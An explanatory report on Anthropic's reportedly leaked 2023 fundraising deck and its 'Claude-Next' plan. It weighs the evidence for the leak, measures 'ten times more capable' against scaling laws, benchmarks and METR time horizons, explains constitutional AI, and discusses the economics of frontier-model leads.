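# Anthropic's leaked 2023 fundraising deck and its plan for "Claude-Next"

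## What was reported in April 2023, and what is known of the document

In the first week of April 2023, the technology news site TechCrunch reported on documents that Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, was using to seek as much as five billion dollars from investors over two years. Anthropic planned to build a model called "Claude-Next", ten times more powerful than the AI models of the day, and estimated that it would cost one billion dollars to develop. The company also predicted in the documents that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Most of that period has now passed, so we can compare the plan and the forecast with what happened.

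### Models, compute and funding rounds

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chatbots built on such models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Anthropic's stated reason for wanting to build frontier models was that safety research needed to experiment on them. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Vox in July 2023 that this need left safety research "very, very bottlenecked".

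The reported training compute for Claude-Next was 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and training compute is the total number used to make a model. Engineers also use "flops" to mean operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed. For scale, AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* cited Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which could perform 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. Running continuously at that speed, Frontier would take about 105 days to perform 10^25 operations. AI companies mostly train models on thousands of connected graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many operations at the same time.

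A pitch deck is the set of slides a company shows investors when it asks for money. The deck in the TechCrunch report was for Anthropic's Series C. Young companies raise venture capital in rounds named by letter, starting with Series A, so Series C is the third major round. In each round, the company and its investors agree on a valuation, or price for the whole company, which determines how large a share the new money buys.

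### Anthropic in the spring of 2023

Anthropic was then about two years old. According to Vox, all seven of its co-founders had worked at OpenAI, many in senior positions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had led safety and policy work there. VentureBeat attributed their departure to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after it took a billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019. Anthropic described itself as "an AI safety and research company" and was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors some protection if shareholders sue them for failing to maximise profit. Daniela Amodei told Vox that, when fundraising, she was open with investors that Anthropic might be the wrong company for them if they cared only about their return.

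Anthropic raised three large sums before its Series C. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million Series A in May 2021. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, the round's stated purpose was to develop AI that people could better understand and control. Anthropic raised a $580 million Series B in April 2022, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Vox reports that FTX's balance sheet listed a $500 million investment in Anthropic, which would be 86 per cent of the round. FTX collapsed that November amid allegations of fraud, and VentureBeat noted in April 2023 that people were still asking whether a bankruptcy court could recover the money.

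Google was the next to invest. In February 2023, as Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, reported, it put in $300 million for a stake of roughly ten per cent, and Anthropic also gained access to Google's cloud computers. (Press reports of the valuation do not quite agree. A tenth of the company for $300 million implies a price of $3 billion, while the New York Times had the deal valuing it at about $5 billion.)

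These investments add up to just over one billion dollars. Sullivan's *Anthropic pulls in another $450 million to build safe AI* gives two totals for the period before the Series C closed: $1 billion from the data firm PitchBook and $1.3 billion from its competitor Crunchbase. The difference is about $300 million. PitchBook lists a raise of that size on 9 March 2023, so the two firms may disagree about whether it was new money or Google's investment recorded under a later date. By either total, the reported budget for Claude-Next alone was close to everything Anthropic had raised since its founding.

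When the deck became news, OpenAI had perhaps ten times Anthropic's funds. By Mollman's account, Microsoft had agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, on top of $3 billion committed earlier. OpenAI was also ahead in products. It had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, its strongest model to that point, in March 2023. Anthropic had been selling a product for a few weeks. It released Claude in March, after a limited test in January, with Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo among its early partners.

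### The reported claims

AIwire, a trade publication on scientific and technical computing, gives the fullest account of the deck outside TechCrunch. VentureBeat, Vox and Sullivan report parts of it. These accounts present some passages as direct quotations from the deck, and the rest is journalists' summary. The table separates the two.

| Subject | What the deck reportedly contained | Whose words | Carried by |
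|---|---|---|---|
| Sum sought | Up to $5 billion over two years | Paraphrase | AIwire, VentureBeat, Vox, Sullivan |
| Round then open | $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, half of it already raised from a "confidential investor" | Paraphrase, except the two quoted words | AIwire |
| Sum for the model | $1 billion, with the model to be built over the next 18 months | Paraphrase | AIwire |
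| Name and type | "Claude-next", a "frontier model" | Quoted | AIwire |
| Promised capability | Ten times more powerful than current AI models | Paraphrase | AIwire |
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOPs | Paraphrase of an estimate by Anthropic | AIwire |
| Hardware | "tens of thousands of GPUs" | Quoted | AIwire |
| Training method | A "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", with references to constitutional AI | First phrase quoted, the rest paraphrase | AIwire |
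| Target industries | Entry into a dozen or more major industries | Paraphrase | AIwire, VentureBeat, Sullivan |
| Prediction: automation | The models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" | Quoted | AIwire, Vox |
| Prediction: the lead | Companies that train the best models of 2025/26 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" | Quoted | AIwire |

Anthropic was seeking $300 million in its Series C round. Its fundraising target over two years was $5 billion, and it planned to spend $1 billion on Claude-Next.

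The promised capability is the vaguest item in the table, and the deck's own wording for it is missing. "Powerful" is AIwire's term. It could refer to test scores, the range of tasks the model could do, or, more loosely, the amount of computation behind it, and AIwire gives neither a measure nor a particular model for comparison. The training method is only a little clearer. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's technique of training a model on its own critiques and judgements, guided by written principles. AIwire mentions it alongside the phrase about self-teaching but does not explain how the two relate.

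VentureBeat quotes TechCrunch's phrase "over a dozen" for the number of industries Anthropic meant to enter, while AIwire and Sullivan write "a dozen". None of them lists the industries. Sullivan adds that Anthropic meant to enter them by selling businesses access to its language models through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's.

The prediction about the lead survives in the most exact form. It opens with "We believe", so Anthropic presented it to investors as a judgement about the future. The plural "companies" allows for several of them to pull ahead together. Anthropic did not write that it would be among them, although an investor reading a request for money would hardly have missed the suggestion. "Subsequent cycles" presumably means later rounds of building, training and releasing a new generation of models. The automation sentence is also hedged, with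 "could begin to". Its subject is "these models", but AIwire did not quote the text before it, which would show which models Anthropic meant.

The start of the timetable is also uncertain. Eighteen months from April 2023 runs to October 2024, but the deck was older than the news about it. Anthropic had raised only half of the $300 million when it wrote the slides. If that was the raise PitchBook dates to 9 March, the deck was written by the beginning of March at the latest, and the eighteen months would end by about September 2024. But PitchBook's entry could equally be based on press reports about a round that was still open, in which case it doesn't help date the deck. A difference of a month or two matters little for a plan on this scale.

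### How good the evidence is

All of this goes back to TechCrunch. VentureBeat and AIwire both credit it with obtaining the documents, and Sullivan describes the deck as "seen by TechCrunch". Vox says only that a deck "leaked earlier this year", and the sentence it quotes had already appeared in AIwire in April. *anthropic observations*, a forum essay, also repeats the five-billion-dollar plan and cites the deck for it. None of these five sources independently confirms what the slides say, so if TechCrunch misread a figure, the others repeat the error.

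AIwire asked Anthropic for comment and printed no reply. Nobody seems to have published the full deck, and Anthropic does not seem to have publicly confirmed that it is genuine. Its date, number of slides and intended readers are unknown, as is whether Anthropic revised the text before the funding round closed.

There are still decent reasons to accept the report. Its details fit what other people learned separately. Word that Anthropic was seeking another $300 million had circulated since March, and in May 2023 the company closed a $450 million Series C led by Spark Capital. Business Standard's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, puts the valuation in that round at $4.5 billion, against the $4.1 billion in the deck. The two figures may differ because investors quote valuations both before and after the new money goes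 in, and $4.1 billion plus $450 million is $4.55 billion. Vox's article also lends the report some support. Its reporter spent time in Anthropic's offices and interviewed several founders, and three months after the leak he treated the deck as fact. This doesn't confirm that the deck was real, but it would have been odd if the people he spoke to had told him it was fake.

The retellings introduce small errors. AIwire places both early rounds in 2022, though the Series A was in 2021, and Sullivan wrongly dates Anthropic's founding to 2020. These errors are a reason to rely on the quoted phrases and treat the paraphrases as approximate.

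A pitch deck is a sales document, so even a perfect copy would show only what Anthropic was willing to tell investors in early 2023. Companies raising money have a strong incentive to describe a large opportunity and a limited time to seize it, and the deck as reported describes both. The founders may have believed everything in it, but the slides alone can't establish whether they did.

### The ten-slide "2022 deck"

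Anyone searching for the document today is likely to find a different deck. On 24 February 2026, Dominguez offered paying subscribers of his newsletter a ten-slide deck that he said Anthropic had used before raising its $580 million Series B (Dominguez, 2026, *Anthropic's 2022 Pitch Deck Just Leaked*). In July he offered it again, with the same description, to readers of a second newsletter (Dominguez, 2026, *Anthropic Raised $580M With No Product. Here Is the Deck*).

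The details in that description are inconsistent. Dominguez dates the deck to "late 2022", but the Series B was in April 2022, according to the Reuters timeline in CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*. He names FTX as lead investor, but FTX was collapsing by late 2022. He says Anthropic had already raised a billion dollars, but it had raised $124 million before the Series B. He gives it 100 employees, but Anthropic's announcement of the round, as summarized by Financial Express, described a team of around 40. He also writes that Claude did not exist yet. That might be true of early 2022, but an Anthropic engineer told Vox that by May of that year the company had built a system as capable as ChatGPT and withheld it.

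Some of the numbers fit early 2023 better. With Google's investment, the total raised does reach a billion dollars. Dominguez also claims a 76-fold rise to a valuation of $380 billion, which implies a starting valuation of $5 billion, the figure the New York Times gave for the Google deal. But the slides do not fit that date either, because by then Claude was already in testing and FTX was bankrupt. This counts against their being the Series C deck under the wrong label. His public descriptions do not mention Claude-Next, the five-billion-dollar plan or either of the two predictions. He also says the pitch "led with safety, not capability", which is hard to reconcile with a deck built around a model ten times more powerful than its rivals. He may have mixed up details from several years, or the slides may be a later reconstruction. Until someone shows a link, the ten slides are not evidence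 of what Anthropic told its Series C investors.

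## The promise: a model ten times more capable, built by "AI self-teaching"

AIwire wrote "10 times more powerful", while Data Phoenix, which also credits TechCrunch for the documents, wrote "ten times more capable". Neither gave a unit, and there isn't an agreed one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that every common measure of AI tracks something related to capability but not capability itself. Whether a model fulfills the promise therefore depends heavily on which measure we choose.

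### Ten times the compute

Compute would be the easiest measure of "ten times more capable," and Anthropic gave investors an estimate of it. But ten times the compute does not make a language model ten times better at predicting text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much models improve as developers spend more compute on them. Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, both later co-founders of Anthropic, were among the authors. Their measure was loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Over a very wide range of compute, the results fitted a simple formula:

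L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Multiplying C by ten multiplies L by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take roughly a million (2^20) times the compute.

The formula predicts that increasing computation from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOPs lowers the loss from about 2.10 to about 1.87. The probability the model gives the correct next token, as a geometric average, rises from about 12 per cent to about 15 per cent, which looks like a small improvement for ten times the computation.

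It can be a much better return than it looks, partly because no model can remove all of the loss. Several continuations of a sentence are usually possible, and nobody can know which one the writer chose. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore wrote the loss as a sum:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. E is the loss that an ideal model would still have. A larger model shrinks the second term and more training text shrinks the third, but neither changes E. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that E might be around 1.7. If that guess is right, the step from 2.10 to 1.87 cuts the avoidable loss from 0.40 to 0.17, so an 11 per cent fall in total loss removes more than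 half of the avoidable part.

A small fall in loss can also bring a new ability. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models' losses with their results on practical tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes their findings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. Models scored about as well as random guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then their scores rose sharply. This threshold was about the same for small and large models. So a developer whose model's loss is just above several thresholds could use ten times the compute and get a model that can do things its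 predecessor couldn't do at all. If the loss had already fallen just below them, the same increase in compute might bring little that a customer would notice.

The 11 per cent figure is only an illustration for a model as large as Claude-Next. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formula would have to fail at about 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, because it would predict lower losses than the training text could support. The 10^25 FLOPs reported for Claude-Next are above that range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats such formulas as local descriptions of a set of experiments, because the exponent can differ between settings.

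The gain from more compute also depends on how a developer uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 2020 estimates relied on models early in training, which made very large models trained on little text look better than they were. Under the 2020 rule, a developer with ten times the compute would build a model about five times larger and train it on twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter worked best, which means that with ten times the compute, model size and text should each grow about 3.2 times. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 flagship, was trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. A company in 2023 could therefore gain quite a lot by dividing its compute better between model size and text, without using ten times as much.

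### Test scores

Investors would probably have taken "ten times more capable" to describe what the model could do. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and most benchmarks report the percentage a model gets right. A model that already scores above 10 per cent can't improve tenfold on that scale. If we count mistakes instead, a rise from 80 to 98 per cent is a tenfold improvement, because errors fall from 20 per cent to 2. Counted by correct answers, the same rise is a factor of 1.2. A simpler example in the forum essay is that someone who gets six questions out of ten right is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

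Chess-style Elo ratings avoid this by comparing models with each other. A rating gap translates into a chance of winning, so "ten times" could mean ten-to-one odds of giving the better answer. But as the essay points out, these odds only describe how often one model beats another. A slight but very consistent advantage could produce them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. It fits all the curves and models together, so success on a hard benchmark counts for more than success on an easy one. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this index, Claude 3 Opus 126.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0.

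Multiplying GPT-4's score by ten gives 1,258, which means nothing because the scale's zero is arbitrary. For convenience, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, but it could just as well have set them at 30 and 50. GPT-4 would then score 25.8, and ten times that would be 258, even though the models were the same. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is just the point where water freezes.

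Differences between scores on the index are informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 4.2 points above GPT-4, and GPT-5 is another 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so by this measure the first improvement was about a fifth of the second. Even this comparison depends on Epoch's modelling assumptions, which is the essay's objection to the index. The essay compares the index to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are the same number of points but may not be equal amounts of intelligence.

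### Length of task

Time has a natural zero, so a tenfold increase in it is meaningful. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people doing them. They also gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success.

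In these tasks, a person takes about a minute to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, nine minutes to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an hour to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working from examples. Rewriting part of a financial testing tool so that it runs much faster on a GPU takes about eight hours.

In revised estimates from a larger suite of 228 tasks, METR (2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. The first Claude model to exceed ten times that, or 35 minutes, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, about 17 times GPT-4's horizon. By this measure, Anthropic released a model more than ten times as capable as GPT-4 in February 2025, four months after the plan's eighteen months ended in October 2024.

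The margin is less comfortable than those figures suggest, because METR's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes and the true value could be just under the mark. METR's announcement of the revision lists no new figures for Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the table uses results from METR's older suite of 170 tasks throughout. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes directly from METR, and the others come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a page of course material that reproduces METR's results. We calculated the multiples by dividing these figures.

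| Model | Released | Time horizon, older suite | Multiple of GPT-3.5 | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 8.9 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 minutes | 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes | 31 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 93 | 10.4 |

On this suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet only just reaches ten times GPT-4. The choice of starting point matters far more than the choice of suite. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and Anthropic may have written its slides before then. If so, the "current AI models" in the promise would have been of the GPT-3.5 generation, and ten times GPT-3.5 is about six minutes. OpenAI came close to that with GPT-4 within weeks, and Anthropic passed it with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, well before its deadline. Anthropic therefore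 kept to its timetable if measured from GPT-3.5 but missed it if measured from GPT-4, and no account of the deck names the model it had in mind.

The industry trend also makes the promise look less extraordinary. To gain a factor of ten in eighteen months, a developer has to double its models' time horizon about every 165 days. On METR's older suite, the time horizon of the best available models has doubled at that rate since 2023. Measured since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days, which would have produced a tenfold gain in about 21 months. If "ten times" meant length of task, Anthropic was promising little more than to keep pace with the best models, though that was still a demanding goal for a company so new to the market.

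Anthropic can't have meant the time horizon, since METR introduced it only in 2025. The measure also has weaknesses. The horizons are about five times shorter for a customer who needs a model to succeed four times out of five. Models also do worse on messy tasks, such as those where the situation changes while they work, and real jobs tend to be messier than METR's tasks.

The time horizon and the Epoch index also differ somewhat on the size of the gap between these models. Epoch has said that, when it launched its index, a five-point gain roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.2-point lead over GPT-4 should correspond to a time horizon about 1.8 times as long, but on METR's older suite it is 3.5 times as long. Uncertainty in the time horizons may explain some of this difference, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have been unusually good at software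 work, which METR's tasks emphasise.

### Which model was Claude-Next?

Anthropic never released a model called Claude-Next, and it does not seem to have said which of its models, if any, came out of the plan. The name may have been a placeholder, since software developers often add "next" to a product's name while they work on its successor. Data Phoenix described Claude-Next as the successor to Claude. We can still compare the main models that Anthropic released during the eighteen months.

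Claude 2 came out in July 2023, three months after the leak and two months after the Series C closed. That is much too soon for a project that was supposed to take 18 months and a billion dollars. Anthropic must have been well into the work on Claude 2 when it showed investors the slides.

Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, is a better candidate for Claude-Next. It was the largest of three models in a new generation, which is roughly what people would expect the next Claude to be. It slightly outperformed the original GPT-4, by 1.1 points on the Epoch index and by one minute on METR's older suite. This is far short of ten times GPT-4's capability, although Opus does meet the tenfold target if the comparison is with GPT-3.5.

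Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months later, in June 2024. Sonnet is the company's mid-sized model, but this version did better than the larger Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's own tests. It was the strongest of these candidates with both measures available, and it got about a third of the way to ten times GPT-4's time horizon.

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best match for Claude-Next by release date. Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, almost exactly eighteen months after the TechCrunch report, with a feature that let it operate a computer by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Many investors would have seen that as a step towards automating office work. But Anthropic presented it as a new version of an existing mid-sized model and kept the same version number. To reach ten times GPT-4 on METR's older suite, it would have needed a time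 horizon of 54 minutes, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet only just reached four months later.

If Claude-Next was just a name for the next large model, my best guess is Claude 3 Opus, but the evidence for any match is thin. After Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic did not release another model in its largest size until Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a gap that doesn't fit any of the candidates. Anthropic may have changed its plans in that time, or spread the budget for one very large model over several smaller ones. Companies often make such changes, and a plan written in early 2023 need not correspond to any single product.

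### What "self-teaching" meant

The phrase "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" is an odd description of a model, because a model is what a training algorithm produces. The phrase probably refers to constitutional AI, since Data Phoenix wrote that Anthropic was basing Claude-Next on that method. Anthropic had published the method four months before the leak. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes in its summary how a harmless assistant is trained "through self-improvement", which is close to the deck's wording.

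The method changes an older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This typically takes tens of thousands of human judgements. Bai and colleagues wanted to see whether an AI model could supply the judgements about harm, with people contributing only a short list of written principles (the "constitution") and a few worked examples.

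The researchers began with a model that people had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it requests meant to provoke bad answers. When they asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then asked the model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they asked for a rewrite, it advised against the idea. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each request, each time using a principle chosen at random from a list of sixteen. They did this for about 183,000 requests, most of which a model had written. Then they trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful.

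The next stage used reinforcement learning. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a separate model judged which answer better fitted one of the principles. The researchers recorded the probability the judge gave each answer, so that uncertain judgements counted for less than confident ones. They combined about 183,000 of these AI judgements about harm with about 135,000 human judgements about helpfulness, and trained a reward model on the mixture. As in the older method, they then adjusted the chatbot to score well with the reward model.

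To test the result, crowdworkers held conversations with pairs of models and picked the better reply at each turn. They found the constitutional model less harmful than models trained on human feedback that were about equally helpful. Earlier harmless models had often met difficult questions with replies such as "I can't answer that", while the new one rarely dodged them and usually explained its objections. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies but had trained the older models on earlier judgements that rewarded evasiveness.

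This was a real advance in controlling a chatbot's behaviour, but it's hard to see how it could have made a model ten times more capable. The model taught itself only about harm, and the researchers still relied on people to teach it to be helpful. Even on harm, the judge had to be able to recognise the better answer, an ability it got from its earlier training. Larger models were better at picking the right answer when Bai and colleagues tested them on 438 pairs. So self-teaching worked better with a more capable model, but the paper contains no evidence that it made a model more capable.

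The criticism step also looks less like learning than the word "self-teaching" suggests. In samples from their largest model, the researchers found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, though the rewritten answers were usually less harmful anyway. When they left out the criticism and asked directly for a rewrite, large models did about as well. The model could apparently already write a harmless answer and mainly had to be asked. However, scores for pure helpfulness fell as the number of rewrites increased, and a model trained for too long began to lecture users or add stock reassurances.

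Constitutional AI could still make a model more valuable. Customers get more use out of a chatbot that explains itself than one that refuses to talk, and a company can improve its product faster if it doesn't need new human judgements for every change. Bai and colleagues also expected that developers could eventually teach helpfulness without human feedback, though they left this for later work. The same loop of answering, judging and adjusting might improve a model's skills wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one, as in much of mathematics and programming. Perhaps "next-gen" referred to such an extension, but the published fragments of the deck contain no explanation of the term. This extension would be a more modest form of self-teaching than having AI systems do AI research and build their own successors, a possibility that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses.

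Since then, Anthropic has used its constitution mainly to govern how Claude behaves. Fortune (2026) reported that the version published that January makes broad safety the model's first priority, which includes letting people oversee AI systems. It also credited the approach with helping Anthropic sell Claude to businesses as the safer choice. Anthropic was already selling Claude partly on safety in 2023, when, according to AIwire, it claimed that constitutional AI made Claude less harmful than ChatGPT and easier to steer.

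## Why a lead might become impossible to close

The deck's boldest claim was that nobody would be able to catch up with the companies that trained the best models of 2025/26. The published extracts contain no argument for this, so the reasoning below is a reconstruction based on the work of economists who study the AI industry and on what AI companies and their critics have said since. Anthropic may have reasoned differently.

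The claim could mean that followers will stay behind for as long as the leaders outspend them, which is true of many expensive industries. It could also mean that followers couldn't catch up even if they had the money. "Too far ahead for anyone" sounds like this second, much stronger claim. For it to be true, the catch-up lag (the time a follower needs to reach a capability the leader already has) would probably have to keep growing.

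### How a lead could pay for itself

Sales are the simplest way a lead could become impossible to close. Customers prefer the best model, so its developer earns the most and can afford the largest training run, which produces the best model of the next generation. OpenAI made a similar argument to its investors in an April 2026 memo described by Quartz (2026). OpenAI presented heavy spending on infrastructure as self-reinforcing, because stronger models and hardware lower costs and so free up money. It also described its lead over Anthropic in computing capacity as "widening".

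The leader can also spread its training costs over more customers. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on training and $50 a year on serving each customer (both figures are invented). With 100 million customers, its average cost is $60 per customer. A competitor with the same training bill and 10 million customers would average $150. The larger company can charge $100, a price at which its competitor makes a loss, and still earn a profit of $4 billion. If it reinvested that profit, it could spend five times as much on training the following year.

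Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the most capable foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses, tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Training is the largest cost, and companies that each train a large model for the same tasks duplicate it. A single model can also serve many industries with fairly small changes, which spreads the training cost further. Anthropic's plan to enter a dozen industries fits this logic well. Vipra and Korinek expected one company or a handful at the frontier, with intense competition among less capable models.

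They did not think that computing costs in 2023 were high enough to keep newcomers out for long, but expected larger models to create a serious barrier. This might explain why Anthropic expected a lead to become impossible to close two or three years later. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates of what OpenAI's models cost to train: about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4 to 5 million for GPT-3, $60 to 100 million for GPT-4 and around $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. If training costs rise at least fivefold with each generation, fewer companies can afford each new one.

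However, high training costs protect a leader only if customers will pay more for its model. When two companies sell equally good models, each can undercut the other until the price approaches the cost of serving customers, which economists call Bertrand competition. In the example above, that cost is $50, and at that price neither company recovers its training costs. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revised version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought the market had come close to this by November 2024, when 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. Observers reported that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Sales can therefore help a company keep a large lead much more than they can help it gain one.

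Companies that are behind also have other sources of money. Anthropic was seeking up to $5 billion within weeks of selling its first product. Cloud computing companies have an extra reason to invest in AI developers, because much of the money comes back to them as revenue. Grogan describes how Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which bought chips and computing from Amazon. He thinks such deals inflated valuations, and he may be right, but they also let a trailing company spend more on training than its own sales could support.

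### Chips, staff and data

A leader might also get priority access to what it needs to buy, and in April 2023 the clearest example was chips. VentureBeat noted that the major cloud providers were limiting what customers could rent, and that start-ups were struggling to find enough specialised computers. Developers with a large partner, such as OpenAI with Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, had some protection. Vipra and Korinek point out that such contracts help a company through a shortage.

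But chip suppliers do better with many customers than with one. Nvidia, which by one estimate had 98 per cent of the data-centre GPU market in early 2024, gave newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave preferential access to its chips to make the cloud market more competitive. This only partly helped followers, because Microsoft then signed a deal with CoreWeave to get more of those chips for OpenAI.

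A leading lab can hold on to its chips more easily than its staff. Vipra and Korinek argue that the few people who can build frontier models usually want a large pay rise to move to a company that is behind their current one. This makes entry more expensive, but a newcomer that hires them also gains the leader's knowledge. Anthropic's founders, for example, had all come from OpenAI. California also bans non-compete clauses, which would otherwise stop employees from leaving for a rival.

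Data could favour the leader in two ways. First, early developers collected text from the web while most of it was open. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of US news sites later blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, and a newcomer would presumably meet similar barriers from the start. Second, users' conversations with a chatbot can help to train its successor, so having more users can lead to a better model, which attracts more users.

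In 2023 Vipra and Korinek considered this effect minor next to the savings from scale. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives it far more weight. In its model, the outcome depends on the ratio between how strongly new data improves a company's product and how quickly the data loses its value. Several companies can survive if this ratio is below a critical value, but above it the market tips towards monopoly. The paper argues that the industry is crossing this point as developers rely more on human feedback and synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write for training. I find this more convincing for human feedback than for synthetic data, because a follower can generate synthetic data without any users if it can afford the computing power. The largest stores of private data also belong to companies such as Google, whether or not they have the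 best model.

### How long first movers stay first

Some people in the industry thought that being early would be enough to win. In an internal email quoted by VentureBeat, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that the first company to introduce a product in a new field "is the long-term winner just because they got started first".

Vipra and Korinek made a more careful argument, using earlier business research by Suarez and Lanzolla, who found that a first mover's advantage depends on how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows. In 2023 they expected the market for foundation models to grow quickly, while the technology advanced in occasional jumps. Under those conditions, they argued, a first mover keeps its advantage only if it spends heavily on products, marketing and distribution. It also has to make the next jump itself and bring it to market before a competitor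 does. For example, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a commercial success.

This is a weaker conclusion than the deck's. High costs can limit the frontier to a few companies at a time, but a newcomer with enough money may still replace one of them.

### The Google memo and the reply to it

At about the time the deck leaked, a senior Google engineer argued in an internal memo that no lab had a lasting "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's term for whatever protects a business from competitors, such as patents, lower costs or a well-known brand. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, names the engineer as Luke Sernau and dates the memo to early April. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*,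 published the text in May, though they said they disagreed with it.

Sernau's main evidence was what had happened to Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta gave researchers access to it in February 2023, and within about a week someone leaked the model's parameters. By mid-March, hobbyists had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer. They could also customise it within hours on a single consumer GPU using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of adjustments.

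A group of universities made a chatbot called Vicuna from LLaMA for about $300, partly by training it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Another chatbot, Koala, cost about $100. When people compared its answers with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He also thought secrecy was pointless because Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them.

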